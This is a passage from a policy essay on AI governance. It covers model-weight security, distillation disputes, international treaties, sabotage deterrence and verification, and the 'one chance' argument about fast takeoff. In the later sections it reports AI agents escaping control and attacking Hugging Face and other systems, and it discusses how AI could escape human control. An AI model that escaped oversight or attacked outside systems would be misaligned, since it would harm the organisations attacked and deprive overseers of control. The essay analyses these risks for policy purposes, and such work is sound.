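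Developers won't protect their models well enough on their own, because keeping weights on isolated machines slows down research and outsiders would suffer most of the harm from a theft. A legal duty to secure the weights can correct this, and it is easier to enforce than a duty to build a safe model. An inspector can count how many employees are able to copy the weights, and can hire a team to try to steal them. But the EU's code of practice exempts a model from its security commitment if anyone can download a more capable one. The exemption makes sense because guarding such a model would achieve little, but it means that the commitment covers fewer models after each strong open release.

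### Distillation

A developer can also copy some of a model's abilities without getting its weights. In *distillation*, the developer asks a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

In September 2026, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026), named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. It alleged that they had extracted billions of tokens (fragments of words) from models including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Moonshot, for example, had allegedly used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. The agencies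 called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development.

The advisory contains little evidence that outsiders can check, and some of its details are puzzling. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used for R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after the original R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models.

Companies have a financial incentive to distil. At an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, ten billion tokens of answers cost $250,000, while the chips for a training run of 10²⁶ operations cost more than $700 million. The actual saving is smaller because a company still has to train a capable model before it can learn much from the answers. But distillation can reduce the experiments and computing it needs afterwards, which would weaken export controls on chips.

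Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique during talks in July, according to Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026). China's commerce ministry said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, as CNA reported in *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). The American agencies also accept that distillation is legitimate in itself. They object to its scale and to companies using intermediaries to get around restrictions on who may use the models.

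American law gives developers little help:

- **Contract.** OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their models' answers to build competing models. But the customer may be an intermediary with no assets, and a Chinese court may not enforce an American judgment against the company behind it.
- **Copyright.** American law requires a human author, so most of a model's answers have no copyright to infringe.
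- **Trade secrets.** The law allows people to work out a secret by studying a product they obtained lawfully. A developer could argue that the customer lied to get access, but it would still have to prove which answers went into which model.
- **Hacking.** In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read the main federal hacking law narrowly, which makes it hard to treat a breach of a website's terms as a crime. Prosecutors would have a better case against customers who used stolen identities.

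Developers therefore rely mostly on closing accounts. The agencies recommend that developers also share information about suspicious customers and subtly worsen their answers to suspected distillers. Honest customers who are wrongly suspected could then pay for bad answers without knowing it. The surest protection is not to sell access to a model, but few companies can afford that for long.

Distillation may not copy every ability equally well. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation might explain K3's weakness at hacking. This is plausible, since American models often refuse such requests and a copy learns very little from a refusal. But K3.1 Pro scored far higher at hacking three months later after more reinforcement learning, even though Moonshot had removed the security tasks.

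### Using the delay to prepare

The former OpenAI board member Helen Toner argued in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that governments should not rely mainly on keeping dangerous AI out of people's hands. The first company to reach a new capability spends an enormous amount, but the cost then falls quickly. Preventing everyone else from getting it would require controlling more and more people and computers, and eventually a degree of surveillance that a free society shouldn't accept. Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide spread an "adaptation buffer", and wants society to use it to build defences.

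Some defences block a step that an attacker needs whichever model they use. For example, companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the buyer is. A 2024 US framework used research funding to enforce this screening. It told federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen, so privately funded buyers could still use companies that don't. Screening software also has to be updated as AI improves. Wittmann and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2025 that AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins could get past some screening software. After a patch, the software caught about 97 percent of the versions most likely to work.

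Software flaws are easier to fix, because a company can write a repair once and send it to everyone. Installing it takes longer. Hospitals and power companies may wait months because they can't easily shut their systems down. Governments can pay to maintain widely used free software and set deadlines for repairs, as CISA already does for federal agencies when attackers are exploiting a known flaw.

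Police can also enforce laws against the harmful act itself. Breaking into a computer or making a biological weapon is a crime with or without AI, so no regulator has to prove anything about the model. This works fairly well against fraud gangs, which offend repeatedly, but badly against people who don't care about being caught or who are in a country that won't arrest them.

We can estimate the value of a delay with an example. A fictional developer, Halden, has a new model that can break into 100,000 hospital and utility systems, and a rule forces Halden to offer it only to approved defenders. Outsiders will match the model after some number of months. The defenders spend the first month testing it and warning system owners, and after that the number of unrepaired systems halves at regular intervals.

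| Months until outsiders match Halden | Still vulnerable if repairs halve the number every two months | Still vulnerable if repairs halve it every month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Halden releases the model to everyone) | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 3 | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| 6 | 17,700 | 3,100 |
| 12 | 2,200 | 49 |

With slow repairs, extending the lag from three months to six protects another 32,300 systems. Speeding up repairs without extending the lag protects 25,000, and doing both protects almost 47,000. Spending on defence therefore makes the rule on Halden more valuable, because the rule allows time for that spending to take effect. If someone steals the weights in the second month, most of the benefit disappears.

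AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models, with their safeguards switched off, broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run. That network had stronger security than the one from April and no planted way in. GPT-6 Astra was available by 23 October 2026 at the latest. If downloadable models continue to trail the leading ones in hacking by four to seven months, anyone will be able to download a model with this ability between late February and late May 2027.

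Whether slowing the leading developers shortens their lead depends on how much outsiders rely on copying them. Suppose outsiders are six months behind Halden, and Halden pauses for three. If outsiders make all their progress by copying Halden's answers, they stall too and stay six months behind. If they make all of it themselves, the lead shrinks to three months, and defenders have less time to prepare for the next dangerous capability. If the American agencies are right that distillation is the core of Chinese development, a pause would shorten the lead less than its critics fear. But two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was one factor among several, which implies that a pause would shorten the lead at least somewhat.

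### Harms that defenders cannot absorb

The main reply to Toner is that some harms have no adequate defence. A company can restore its computers from a backup after an attack, but an engineered pandemic would kill people before anyone could develop a vaccine. In 2020, regulators first authorized a fully tested Covid vaccine about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, which was exceptionally fast. Screening DNA orders reduces the risk, but an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't screen. Stockpiling protective equipment and improving ventilation in public buildings would help against any virus, but these measures take years and the lag is only months.

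This is a good reason to keep the most dangerous biological abilities out of open-weight models, but it doesn't refute Toner's point about cost. As the computing needed for a dangerous model falls, even a strict ban on publishing weights will eventually fail, and a country that relied on the ban alone will then have no defences. Governments therefore need to start first on the defences that take longest to build, well before any model makes them necessary, and use restrictions until those defences are ready.

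For hacking, a lag of around five months may be enough to repair the most important systems if their owners act quickly, so a rule that delays general release can prevent much of the harm. For pandemics, five months is far too short, and a rule has to prevent the release of dangerous models for much longer. It would therefore have to bind the developers of the strongest open-weight models, and most of those developers are in China.

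## States that do not accept the rules

Only the Chinese government can order Moonshot or Alibaba to keep a model's weights private. If it declines, or builds a more dangerous model itself, American and European regulators have nobody to fine.

### Where domestic law stops

A regulator ultimately relies on its own country's police and courts, which can do little when the developer is a government. Courts generally refuse to judge what a foreign state does in its official capacity. A government that runs its own programme would have to enforce the rules against itself, and legislators often exempt it. The EU's AI Act, for example, doesn't apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

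A government can shelter a private developer from other countries' laws by refusing to extradite its staff, ignoring foreign judgments and classifying its records. In 2014, American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, but none of them has stood trial.

Fear of a foreign programme also weakens rules at home, because a country that halts its leading developer loses time and gains little safety if a rival builds the same thing. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) guessed that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. Amodei rejects a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". This situation corresponds to high enmity in the 2013 race model, the case in which teams take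 the fewest precautions.

The risk that a rival will pull ahead is a strong argument against a long halt by one country, but a much weaker one against a three-week safety test. It is also a reason to support rules that protect model weights from theft, since those slow the rival down. But officials in Beijing can make the same argument about Washington, so both countries may race even if both would prefer to slow down. Governments could try to prevent such a race by agreeing on limits they can check, withholding chips from states that refuse rules, or threatening to sabotage dangerous projects.

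### A verified agreement

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. They wrote out a complete treaty to prevent it. Like *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an earlier draft, theirs borrows from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons, but it goes into far more detail. The United States and China would lead it, and its main limits apply to training:

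| Operations used | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | The developer submits its code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Above 10²³, for further training of an existing model | Banned |

The draft would ban AI training starting at a hundredth of California's threshold for training compute. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, used about three times that much.

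To enforce these limits, members would have 120 days to move every group of more than 16 H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) into declared facilities. They would register the chips, update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any. Inspectors would monitor the facilities continuously with cameras and power measurements, and could rerun a declared job to check whether it matched the declaration. If they couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

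The most controversial part is a ban on research that makes AI more capable or cheaper to train. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers. They think the ban is feasible because leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, and governments could interview them and offer asylum to those who report violations.

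A member that suspected a secret project could ask for a *challenge inspection*, a visit to a site the other side hasn't declared. The host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the treaty's Executive Council would have to approve each visit by consensus, and its only initial members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. That is a serious flaw in a treaty designed for countries that don't trust each other. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. Even so, no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years.

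An accused state would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it. The council could then demand more monitoring, make the state give up chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member could sabotage, seize or bomb the facilities, and the others would promise not to treat this as aggression. A nuclear power seems very unlikely to keep that promise after a strike on its own soil.

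Scher and colleagues accept that governments don't yet want such a treaty, that it would give up America's lead, and that states could abuse its surveillance powers. They reply that a race would concentrate power even more, because whoever controlled a superintelligence might answer to nobody. That reply depends on superintelligence being near. Someone who thinks it is decades away would see very little benefit in return for the surveillance and the research ban.

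The draft treaty is also already dated. It mostly restricts training, and its designers warned that once a dangerous model exists, governments would also need more intrusive controls on how people run it. By late 2026, AI was writing most of the code at leading laboratories, and anyone could download a model with strong hacking skills. A treaty signed now would probably need those controls from the start.

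### A club with something to withhold

Belfield proposes a less demanding bargain. An International AI Agency, modelled on the agency that inspects nuclear plants, would certify that a country regulates frontier AI properly. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", countries without a certificate couldn't import advanced chips. A state would join if it valued the chips more than the freedom it gave up, which is roughly the choice a company faces when deciding whether to stay in a regulated market.

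The United States and the few allies in the chip supply chain could start a club without everyone's consent, and a Gulf state that wants large data centres would have nowhere else to buy the hardware. Scher and colleagues use the same incentive in their proposed treaty, which would normally allow chip sales to members and refuse them to everyone else. The treaty would be stricter about chipmaking machines, because a country could join, build its own factories and then leave.

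China is the difficult case because it has its own chip industry, though a weak one, and a government willing to pay heavily for independence. American controls have restricted its access to advanced chips since 2022 without persuading it to accept foreign oversight of its AI. But this doesn't fairly test whether a club would work, because Washington never offered to lift the controls in return for China accepting safety rules. The United States imposed them because China is a rival, so China can't get them removed by regulating AI companies such as Moonshot.

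A club run by the countries that are already ahead will also look like a cartel. The Indian politician Jaswant Singh attacked the nuclear treaty as "nuclear apartheid" in 1998, just after India, which had not signed it, tested nuclear weapons. China's premier, Li Qiang, warned in 2025 that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. Belfield tries to answer this objection by having the agency share AI's benefits as well as carry out inspections. That would help win over countries that mainly want access to AI, but it would do less to persuade a country that wants to lead.

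### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025), assumes much less trust. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They argue that any great power would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than risk being dominated by the AI or having it escape control. Knowing this, each side would hold back. They call this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, and think it already describes the great powers' situation.

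A state might escalate its sabotage in steps, first spying on the project, then secretly corrupting its training runs, then attacking its power supply or cooling with malware, and finally bombing the data centre. To keep this from turning into a war, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to make the steps clear in advance, build large data centres away from cities, and let rivals see enough to know that nobody is rushing to build superintelligence.

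MAIM is attractive because it does not require states to sign an agreement. It also gives governments a reason to accept inspections, since a state that can show its data centres are harmless is less likely to lose them.

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research institute RAND disputed the comparison between MAIM and nuclear deterrence in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see, whereas under MAIM a state has to strike first, based on intelligence about what a computer program may soon be able to do. Like a regulator with blocking power, the state could allow a dangerous project or block a safe one, but blocking a safe one would be an act of war.

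Sabotage also tends to delay a programme rather than end it. The Stuxnet malware, which the United States and Israel reportedly built, destroyed about a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. In November 2026, Trump was still telling China's president, Xi Jinping, that Iran "cannot have a nuclear weapon" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). An AI project should be harder to set back than a centrifuge programme, since the developer can keep copies of the weights elsewhere and its researchers remember what they learned.

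Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. A threat to bomb a data centre in China or the United States is much less believable, so in practice MAIM probably means spying and malware. These might delay a rival by months, which is useful if someone is negotiating in the meantime.

### What inspectors could see in two earlier treaties

In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991, they had destroyed 2,692 of them, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American. Each side could make up to 185 short-notice inspections over 13 years, with the annual limit falling from 20 to 15 and then to 10.

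Missiles suited this kind of checking. They were many metres long, came from a few known factories, and needed flight tests that the other side could track. The limit was also zero, so finding a single missile would prove a violation.

The hardest case was the Soviet factory at Votkinsk, which had made the banned SS-20 and still made a permitted long-range missile with a similar first stage. American inspectors lived outside the gate for up to 13 years, measuring vehicles large enough to carry a missile and X-raying some of them. They didn't need to enter the factory because the two missiles differed physically.

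AI chips come from a few factories and the largest data centres are easy to find, but inspectors also have to find out what the chips are computing. The same chip can answer customers' questions in the morning and train a forbidden model in the afternoon, and an X-ray would show no difference. That means going inside a rival's most valuable facilities. A total ban on chips would also be a poor rule, because hospitals and banks use them.

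The Montreal Protocol, also from 1987, is the best precedent for a club. It restricted chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs in refrigerators and spray cans. Members had to stop importing these chemicals from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993, unless the non-member showed that it was obeying the limits. Poorer members got ten extra years to comply and a fund worth up to $240 million over its first three years. China joined in 1991, and South Korea and India in 1992. By 2009, every member of the United Nations had ratified the treaty.

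The economist Scott Barrett attributes much of the treaty's success to its trade restrictions. A country outside the treaty would lose customers and supplies, and each new member increased the loss. A chip club could work the same way as long as its members made most of the world's chips.

Scientists in any country could check compliance with the Montreal Protocol by measuring CFCs in the air. A secret training run releases nothing comparable, and its high electricity use does not by itself distinguish it from other heavy users, such as aluminium smelters.

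Countries also gave up little by signing either treaty. Companies had substitutes for CFCs, and the two superpowers kept thousands of other nuclear weapons. A country that stopped training stronger AI would give up what it may regard as the world's most valuable technology, with nothing to replace it. The precedents therefore make a chip registry look feasible, but they are little help in predicting whether governments would accept a cap on training.

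### What Washington and Beijing had agreed

After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the US and Chinese governments announced a regular AI dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. Their announcements, both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, and *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted that the leaders had not signed a formal AI agreement.

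The hotline is meant for accidents. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that either side should be able to warn the other promptly of a serious incident, according to Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026). If an American company's agents escaped and attacked a Chinese hospital, a call from Washington might keep Beijing from treating it as a deliberate attack. But OpenAI learned that its agents had attacked Hugging Face only when Hugging Face told it. In a case like that, Washington would not know about the attack until Beijing reported it.

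AI errors are another reason to have a hotline. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) relays a CNN report that in the spring an American military analyst's chatbot produced a false finding that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. US forces had begun an operation to board the ship when a senior analyst noticed the error. The Pentagon declined to comment.

Much about the hotline remained undecided. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Huxiu describes a dispute over who decides whether an incident is serious, and says the US trade representative had ruled out discussing chip export controls. China still attended the September talks, less than two weeks after the American accusations of distillation.

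Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, called for the November dialogue to go further and set shared risk grades, deadlines for reporting an escaped model and consequences for failing to report one. These terms would come much closer to an enforceable rule. But when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump rejected global AI regulation while Xi called for cooperation on safety, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported. Five days later, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the dialogue as planned for that month, and neither government had announced any results.

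China's own proposals for global governance are broader and vaguer. Xi launched a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. In July 2025, China published an action plan and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai. These plans stress equal access for developing countries and a larger role for the United Nations, but they include no limits on training and no inspections. Xi's call for cooperation may be sincere, but it has committed China to very little so far. An offer to let foreign inspectors into a Chinese data centre would be better evidence of sincerity.

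Some of the pressure for verification comes from inside the AI companies. In an open letter of 28 July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 of their employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The request commits nobody to slowing down, but neither the US nor China could safely agree to slow down without tools for checking the other's data centres. Amodei also wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping the export controls.

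Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chip monitoring that a competent state couldn't secretly defeat, and say that little progress had been made since. Fitting it to existing chips could take another year or two. If work had started in earnest when the employees wrote their letter, the first fully monitored data centres might appear between 2029 and 2033. Until then, a treaty would have to rely on people monitoring the chips in person.

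### A violation found late

Even good monitoring is useless if it finds a violation only after the project has finished. The next table shows how easily Scher and colleagues think governments could find each group of chips, and how long those chips would need for a training run. The times assume each chip works about two and a half times as fast as in the earlier estimate that a run of 10²⁶ operations needs 29,000 H100s.

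| H100s in the secret project | How easy to find | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Very hard | 2 years | 200 years |
| 100 | Hard | 4 months | 32 years |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 3 years |
| 10,000 | Probably easy | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 100,000 | Easy | 3 hours | 12 days |

A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could break the treaty's limit in 12 days. The treaty allows five days for an explanation and one more to admit inspectors, so the run could easily finish before they arrived. That alone wouldn't be a disaster, because companies were already training models of that size in 2024. If the real danger starts at 10²⁶ operations, the same cluster would need another three years to get there, which would give the inspectors enough time.

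The gap between the legal limit and the dangerous level therefore matters more than the limit itself, and the gap shrinks as better methods reduce the compute needed. If that compute keeps falling threefold a year, the hundredfold gap will disappear in a little over four years. This is the best argument for the research ban, but the ban is also the hardest part of the treaty to verify, because a few people with ordinary computers could break it.

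Governments have been slow to deal with past treaty violations. According to American officials, Russia began testing a cruise missile banned by the INF Treaty in about 2008. The United States accused Russia publicly in 2014 and left the treaty in 2019, and Russia kept the missile. The Montreal Protocol worked better. Emissions of one banned CFC began rising after 2012, and scientists reported the rise in 2018. The next year, they traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again. The fall still came about six years after the increase began, but a few extra years of CFC emissions do limited damage.

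Suppose intelligence agencies have a chance h of discovering a secret project in any month, the project needs T months, and governments need R months to agree on a response and carry it out. They stop the project in time with probability

1 − (1 − h)ᵀ⁻ᴿ,

as long as T is greater than R. If h is 10 percent and the response takes two months, they stop 90 percent of two-year projects and 65 percent of one-year projects, but only 19 percent of four-month projects. If the response takes six months, every four-month project succeeds, however good the intelligence.

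Doubling the monthly chance of discovery to 20 percent would raise the share of four-month projects stopped from 19 to 36 percent. Cutting the response time to one month, perhaps by agreeing on sanctions in advance, would raise it to 27 percent. Both changes together would raise it to 49 percent, so a state willing to take the risk would still succeed about half the time.

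## Making rules when there may be only one chance

Governments can usually respond late and still succeed, because they can try again after most mistakes. Air travel became safe largely in this way. On 17 July 1996, TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747, exploded off Long island, killing all 230 people on board. American regulators had assumed that engineers could keep every spark away from a fuel tank, so they tolerated explosive vapour inside it. Investigators concluded in 2000 that vapour in the central tank had exploded, probably because of a short circuit, and that the assumption was wrong. In 2008, the FAA required airlines to make the vapour itself less likely to burn, usually by adding nitrogen, and gave them nine years to refit existing planes.

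The new rule took twelve years. In the meantime, another airliner's fuel tank exploded on the ground in Bangkok, killing a flight attendant. But each explosion destroyed only one plane, and everyone else could keep flying, investigating and debating the rule.

### The one-chance argument

Powerful AI might not leave time for such a correction. The argument has three premises:

1. Without adequate rules, AI will go from something people can correct or switch off to something they can't.
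2. This change will take less time than people need to notice that the rules are failing and replace them.
3. Once AI is out of control, people can't enforce a new rule on it or undo the harm.

If all three are true, the rules in force when the change begins decide the outcome, as far as rules can. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a well-known technical version of this argument in 2022. He wrote that researchers would have to make a dangerously powerful AI safe on the "first critical try".

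The argument doesn't require AI to advance overnight. If control were lost over three years, a revision to the law that took five years would still come too late.

A simple model shows how much depends on surviving failure. Let a be the probability that an attempt at a rule works, and s the probability that society survives if it doesn't. Eventual success, P, can come about in two ways. Either the rule works, or it fails, society survives, and lawmakers are back where they started:

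P = a + (1 − a)sP, which gives P = a/(1 − (1 − a)s).

| Chance of surviving a failure (s) | P if a = 0.5 | P if a = 0.7 | P if a = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

If society can survive every failure, even clumsy lawmakers will eventually find a rule that works, and a better first rule only reduces the number of accidents before then. But the outcome depends entirely on the first rule if any failure would be fatal to society, because lawmakers would have no chance to correct it.

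A few attempts would give lawmakers most of the benefit of unlimited attempts. With a at 0.7 and s at 0.9, the chance of success is 70 percent with one attempt, 89 percent with two and 94 percent with three. A single rule would need an 89 percent chance of working to match two attempts. Gaining enough time for one revision may be easier than writing a rule that good.

The model assumes that a stays the same. In practice, lawmakers may learn from a failure, which raises a, or face a more capable AI the next time, which lowers it. The model also treats failures as independent, although a blind spot that made one rule fail may make the next fail too. It assumes that people notice when a rule has failed. It also assumes that a rule that works keeps working, which is doubtful for AI. If each of ten generations of models needed its own successful rule, a 96 percent chance of success each time would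 give only a 66 percent chance of getting through all ten. With one attempt per generation and a 70 percent chance each time, the overall chance would be 3 percent. Nobody knows the true values of a and s for AI, so the model is useful for comparing policies but not for predicting outcomes.

### How slowly law moves

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models in August 2026, 64 months later. The original proposal had no rules for such models. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, notes that the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 triggered major last-minute revisions. The Commission's enforcement power began 44 months after that release. Legislators built in some of the delay to give companies time to prepare.

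California moved faster, taking 23 months from the introduction of SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, to the day SB 53 took effect. But SB 53's reporting rules did not cover the attack on Hugging Face six months later, and the corrected version may not take effect until 2028.

METR's 2025 study *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* estimated that the length of the software tasks AI could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, AI could complete tasks ten times longer after 23 months and more than 500 times longer after 64. In his June essay, Amodei worried that even the early steps governments were taking were at least a year behind the technology.

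Legislatures can hurry in a crisis. In March 2020, the US Congress passed a $2.2 trillion relief package 16 days after the World Health Organization called Covid a pandemic. But by then the danger was obvious, and sending people money is easier than writing technical rules for a technology that few legislators understand.

### Fast or gradual takeoff

In a *gradual takeoff*, AI takes years or decades to go from roughly human-level to far superhuman, and people can study many intermediate systems. A *fast takeoff* takes months or less. The main reason to expect a fast one is that AI could do AI research, so that each improvement speeds up the next.

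AI already does some of this research. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Claude worked under human supervision. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the trend is probably more informative than the exact number. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that outside evaluators check such figures.

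METR, the non-profit that spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, looked at results instead, and concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny reports that scores on Anthropic's version of a broad index of benchmarks were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

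A takeoff requires the pace of AI progress to keep rising. A one-time doubling would fit ten years of progress into five, but it wouldn't be a takeoff without further acceleration. METR reported that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life". It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The pace is also becoming harder to track. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that the abilities that matter most for AI research are getting harder to measure.

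Whether the pace keeps rising depends partly on the *returns to research effort*, r, which is the number of times AI's effectiveness doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Suppose AI does all the research. Each time its effectiveness doubles, it does twice as much research per month, but the next doubling requires 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last one. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The table assumes the first doubling takes six months.

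| r | Second doubling takes | Ten doublings (about a thousandfold) take |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | About 510 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 5.3 months | About 3 years |
| 2 | 4.2 months | 20 months |

A small difference in r can determine whether progress takes off or fizzles out. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reviews the evidence and finds that diminishing returns would probably not prevent a takeoff, but this conclusion rests on limited data and simplified models.

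Limited compute could still prevent a takeoff. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and a company can't double its chips as easily as it copies its software. The same review concludes that software progress alone couldn't cause a takeoff if experiments need proportionally more compute as the largest training runs grow, and nobody knows whether they do. AI has also relied heavily on text from the internet and demonstrations by experts, which AI researchers may not be able to replace. According to the review, a takeoff driven by software is still consistent with the existing evidence.

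The summer's incidents fit a gradual takeoff, in which people survive early failures that serve as warnings. OpenAI's agents escaped, did limited damage and prompted two state attorneys general to go to court. But surviving an escape by the models of 2026 is weak evidence that people would survive one by a far more capable model. Even a gradual takeoff could move faster than the law. When r is 1, progress does not accelerate, but a thousandfold improvement still takes only 60 months, slightly less than the EU needed to write and begin enforcing its rules.

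### Getting it right or getting another try

A government can try to make its first rule more likely to work, or it can try to give itself more attempts by revising rules faster, stopping failures before they become disasters, or slowing AI development.

| Response | How it would help | Does it assume one chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Building expertise early | Officials understand AI better and can write rules sooner | No, it makes later revisions faster |
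| Triggers agreed in advance | A stricter rule starts without a new vote | Yes |
| Delegated powers | An agency can revise a rule without the legislature | No, it creates more attempts |
| Emergency powers | Officials can halt a failure before it spreads | No, they make failures more survivable |
| Expiry dates | Legislators have to reconsider a rule | No, they force a second attempt |
| Drills | Officials make their mistakes in practice | Yes |
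| A wait between model generations | People have longer to respond to each model | No, it creates more attempts |

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues that governments should avoid strict rules for now but prepare to write good ones quickly. It assumes that transformative AI might arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what it will be able to do, that its military uses will make some government oversight necessary, and that a competent regulator takes years to build. A government that waits until the danger is obvious will lack the staff, information and legal powers to deal with it.

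Their plan includes confidential reports from developers, audits, government testing, whistleblower protection and better security for model weights. They also suggest a "reserve corps" of industry experts whom the government could call on in an emergency. They want Congress not to override state AI laws until it has a federal rule to replace them. Only 27 bills became federal law in 2023, so if Congress overrode state laws first, the gap might last a long time.

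The plan is radical mainly in how much it would spend. Winter and Bullock argue that the stakes justify almost unlimited spending, even on measures with a 95 percent chance of being useless. That goes too far, because few people can test a frontier model, and each one assigned to a useless project is unavailable for a better one. But their main point is sound, since the preparations cost developers little and would be useful under almost any later rule.

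The plan also depends on getting enough warning. Winter and Bullock would add strict rules once it became clear that society needed them, but in a fast takeoff that might be only a few weeks before it was too late. A well-staffed agency that still had to ask Congress for a new law couldn't do much in that time. Its expertise would be far more useful if it already had the power to act.

#### Triggers

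Legislators can pass a strict rule now that takes effect only if a specified event happens. For example, a law could require a licence for further training once AI agents can complete month-long research projects without help. Winter and Bullock suggest such "if-then commitments" as one way to keep AI rules flexible, because rigid rules written early are more likely to be badly aimed and become obsolete.

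The trigger has to be set well below the dangerous level of ability. If an ability doubles every D months and the government needs R months to put the strict rule into practice, the trigger should be no higher than 2^(−R/D) times the dangerous level. If the ability doubles every seven months and the government needs a year to hire inspectors and issue licences, the limit is about 30 percent of the dangerous level. If the ability doubles every four months, it is 12.5 percent. If the measurement could also be wrong by a factor of two, that limit should be halved, to about 6 percent. With a trigger this low, the rule will often apply to models that turn out to be harmless.

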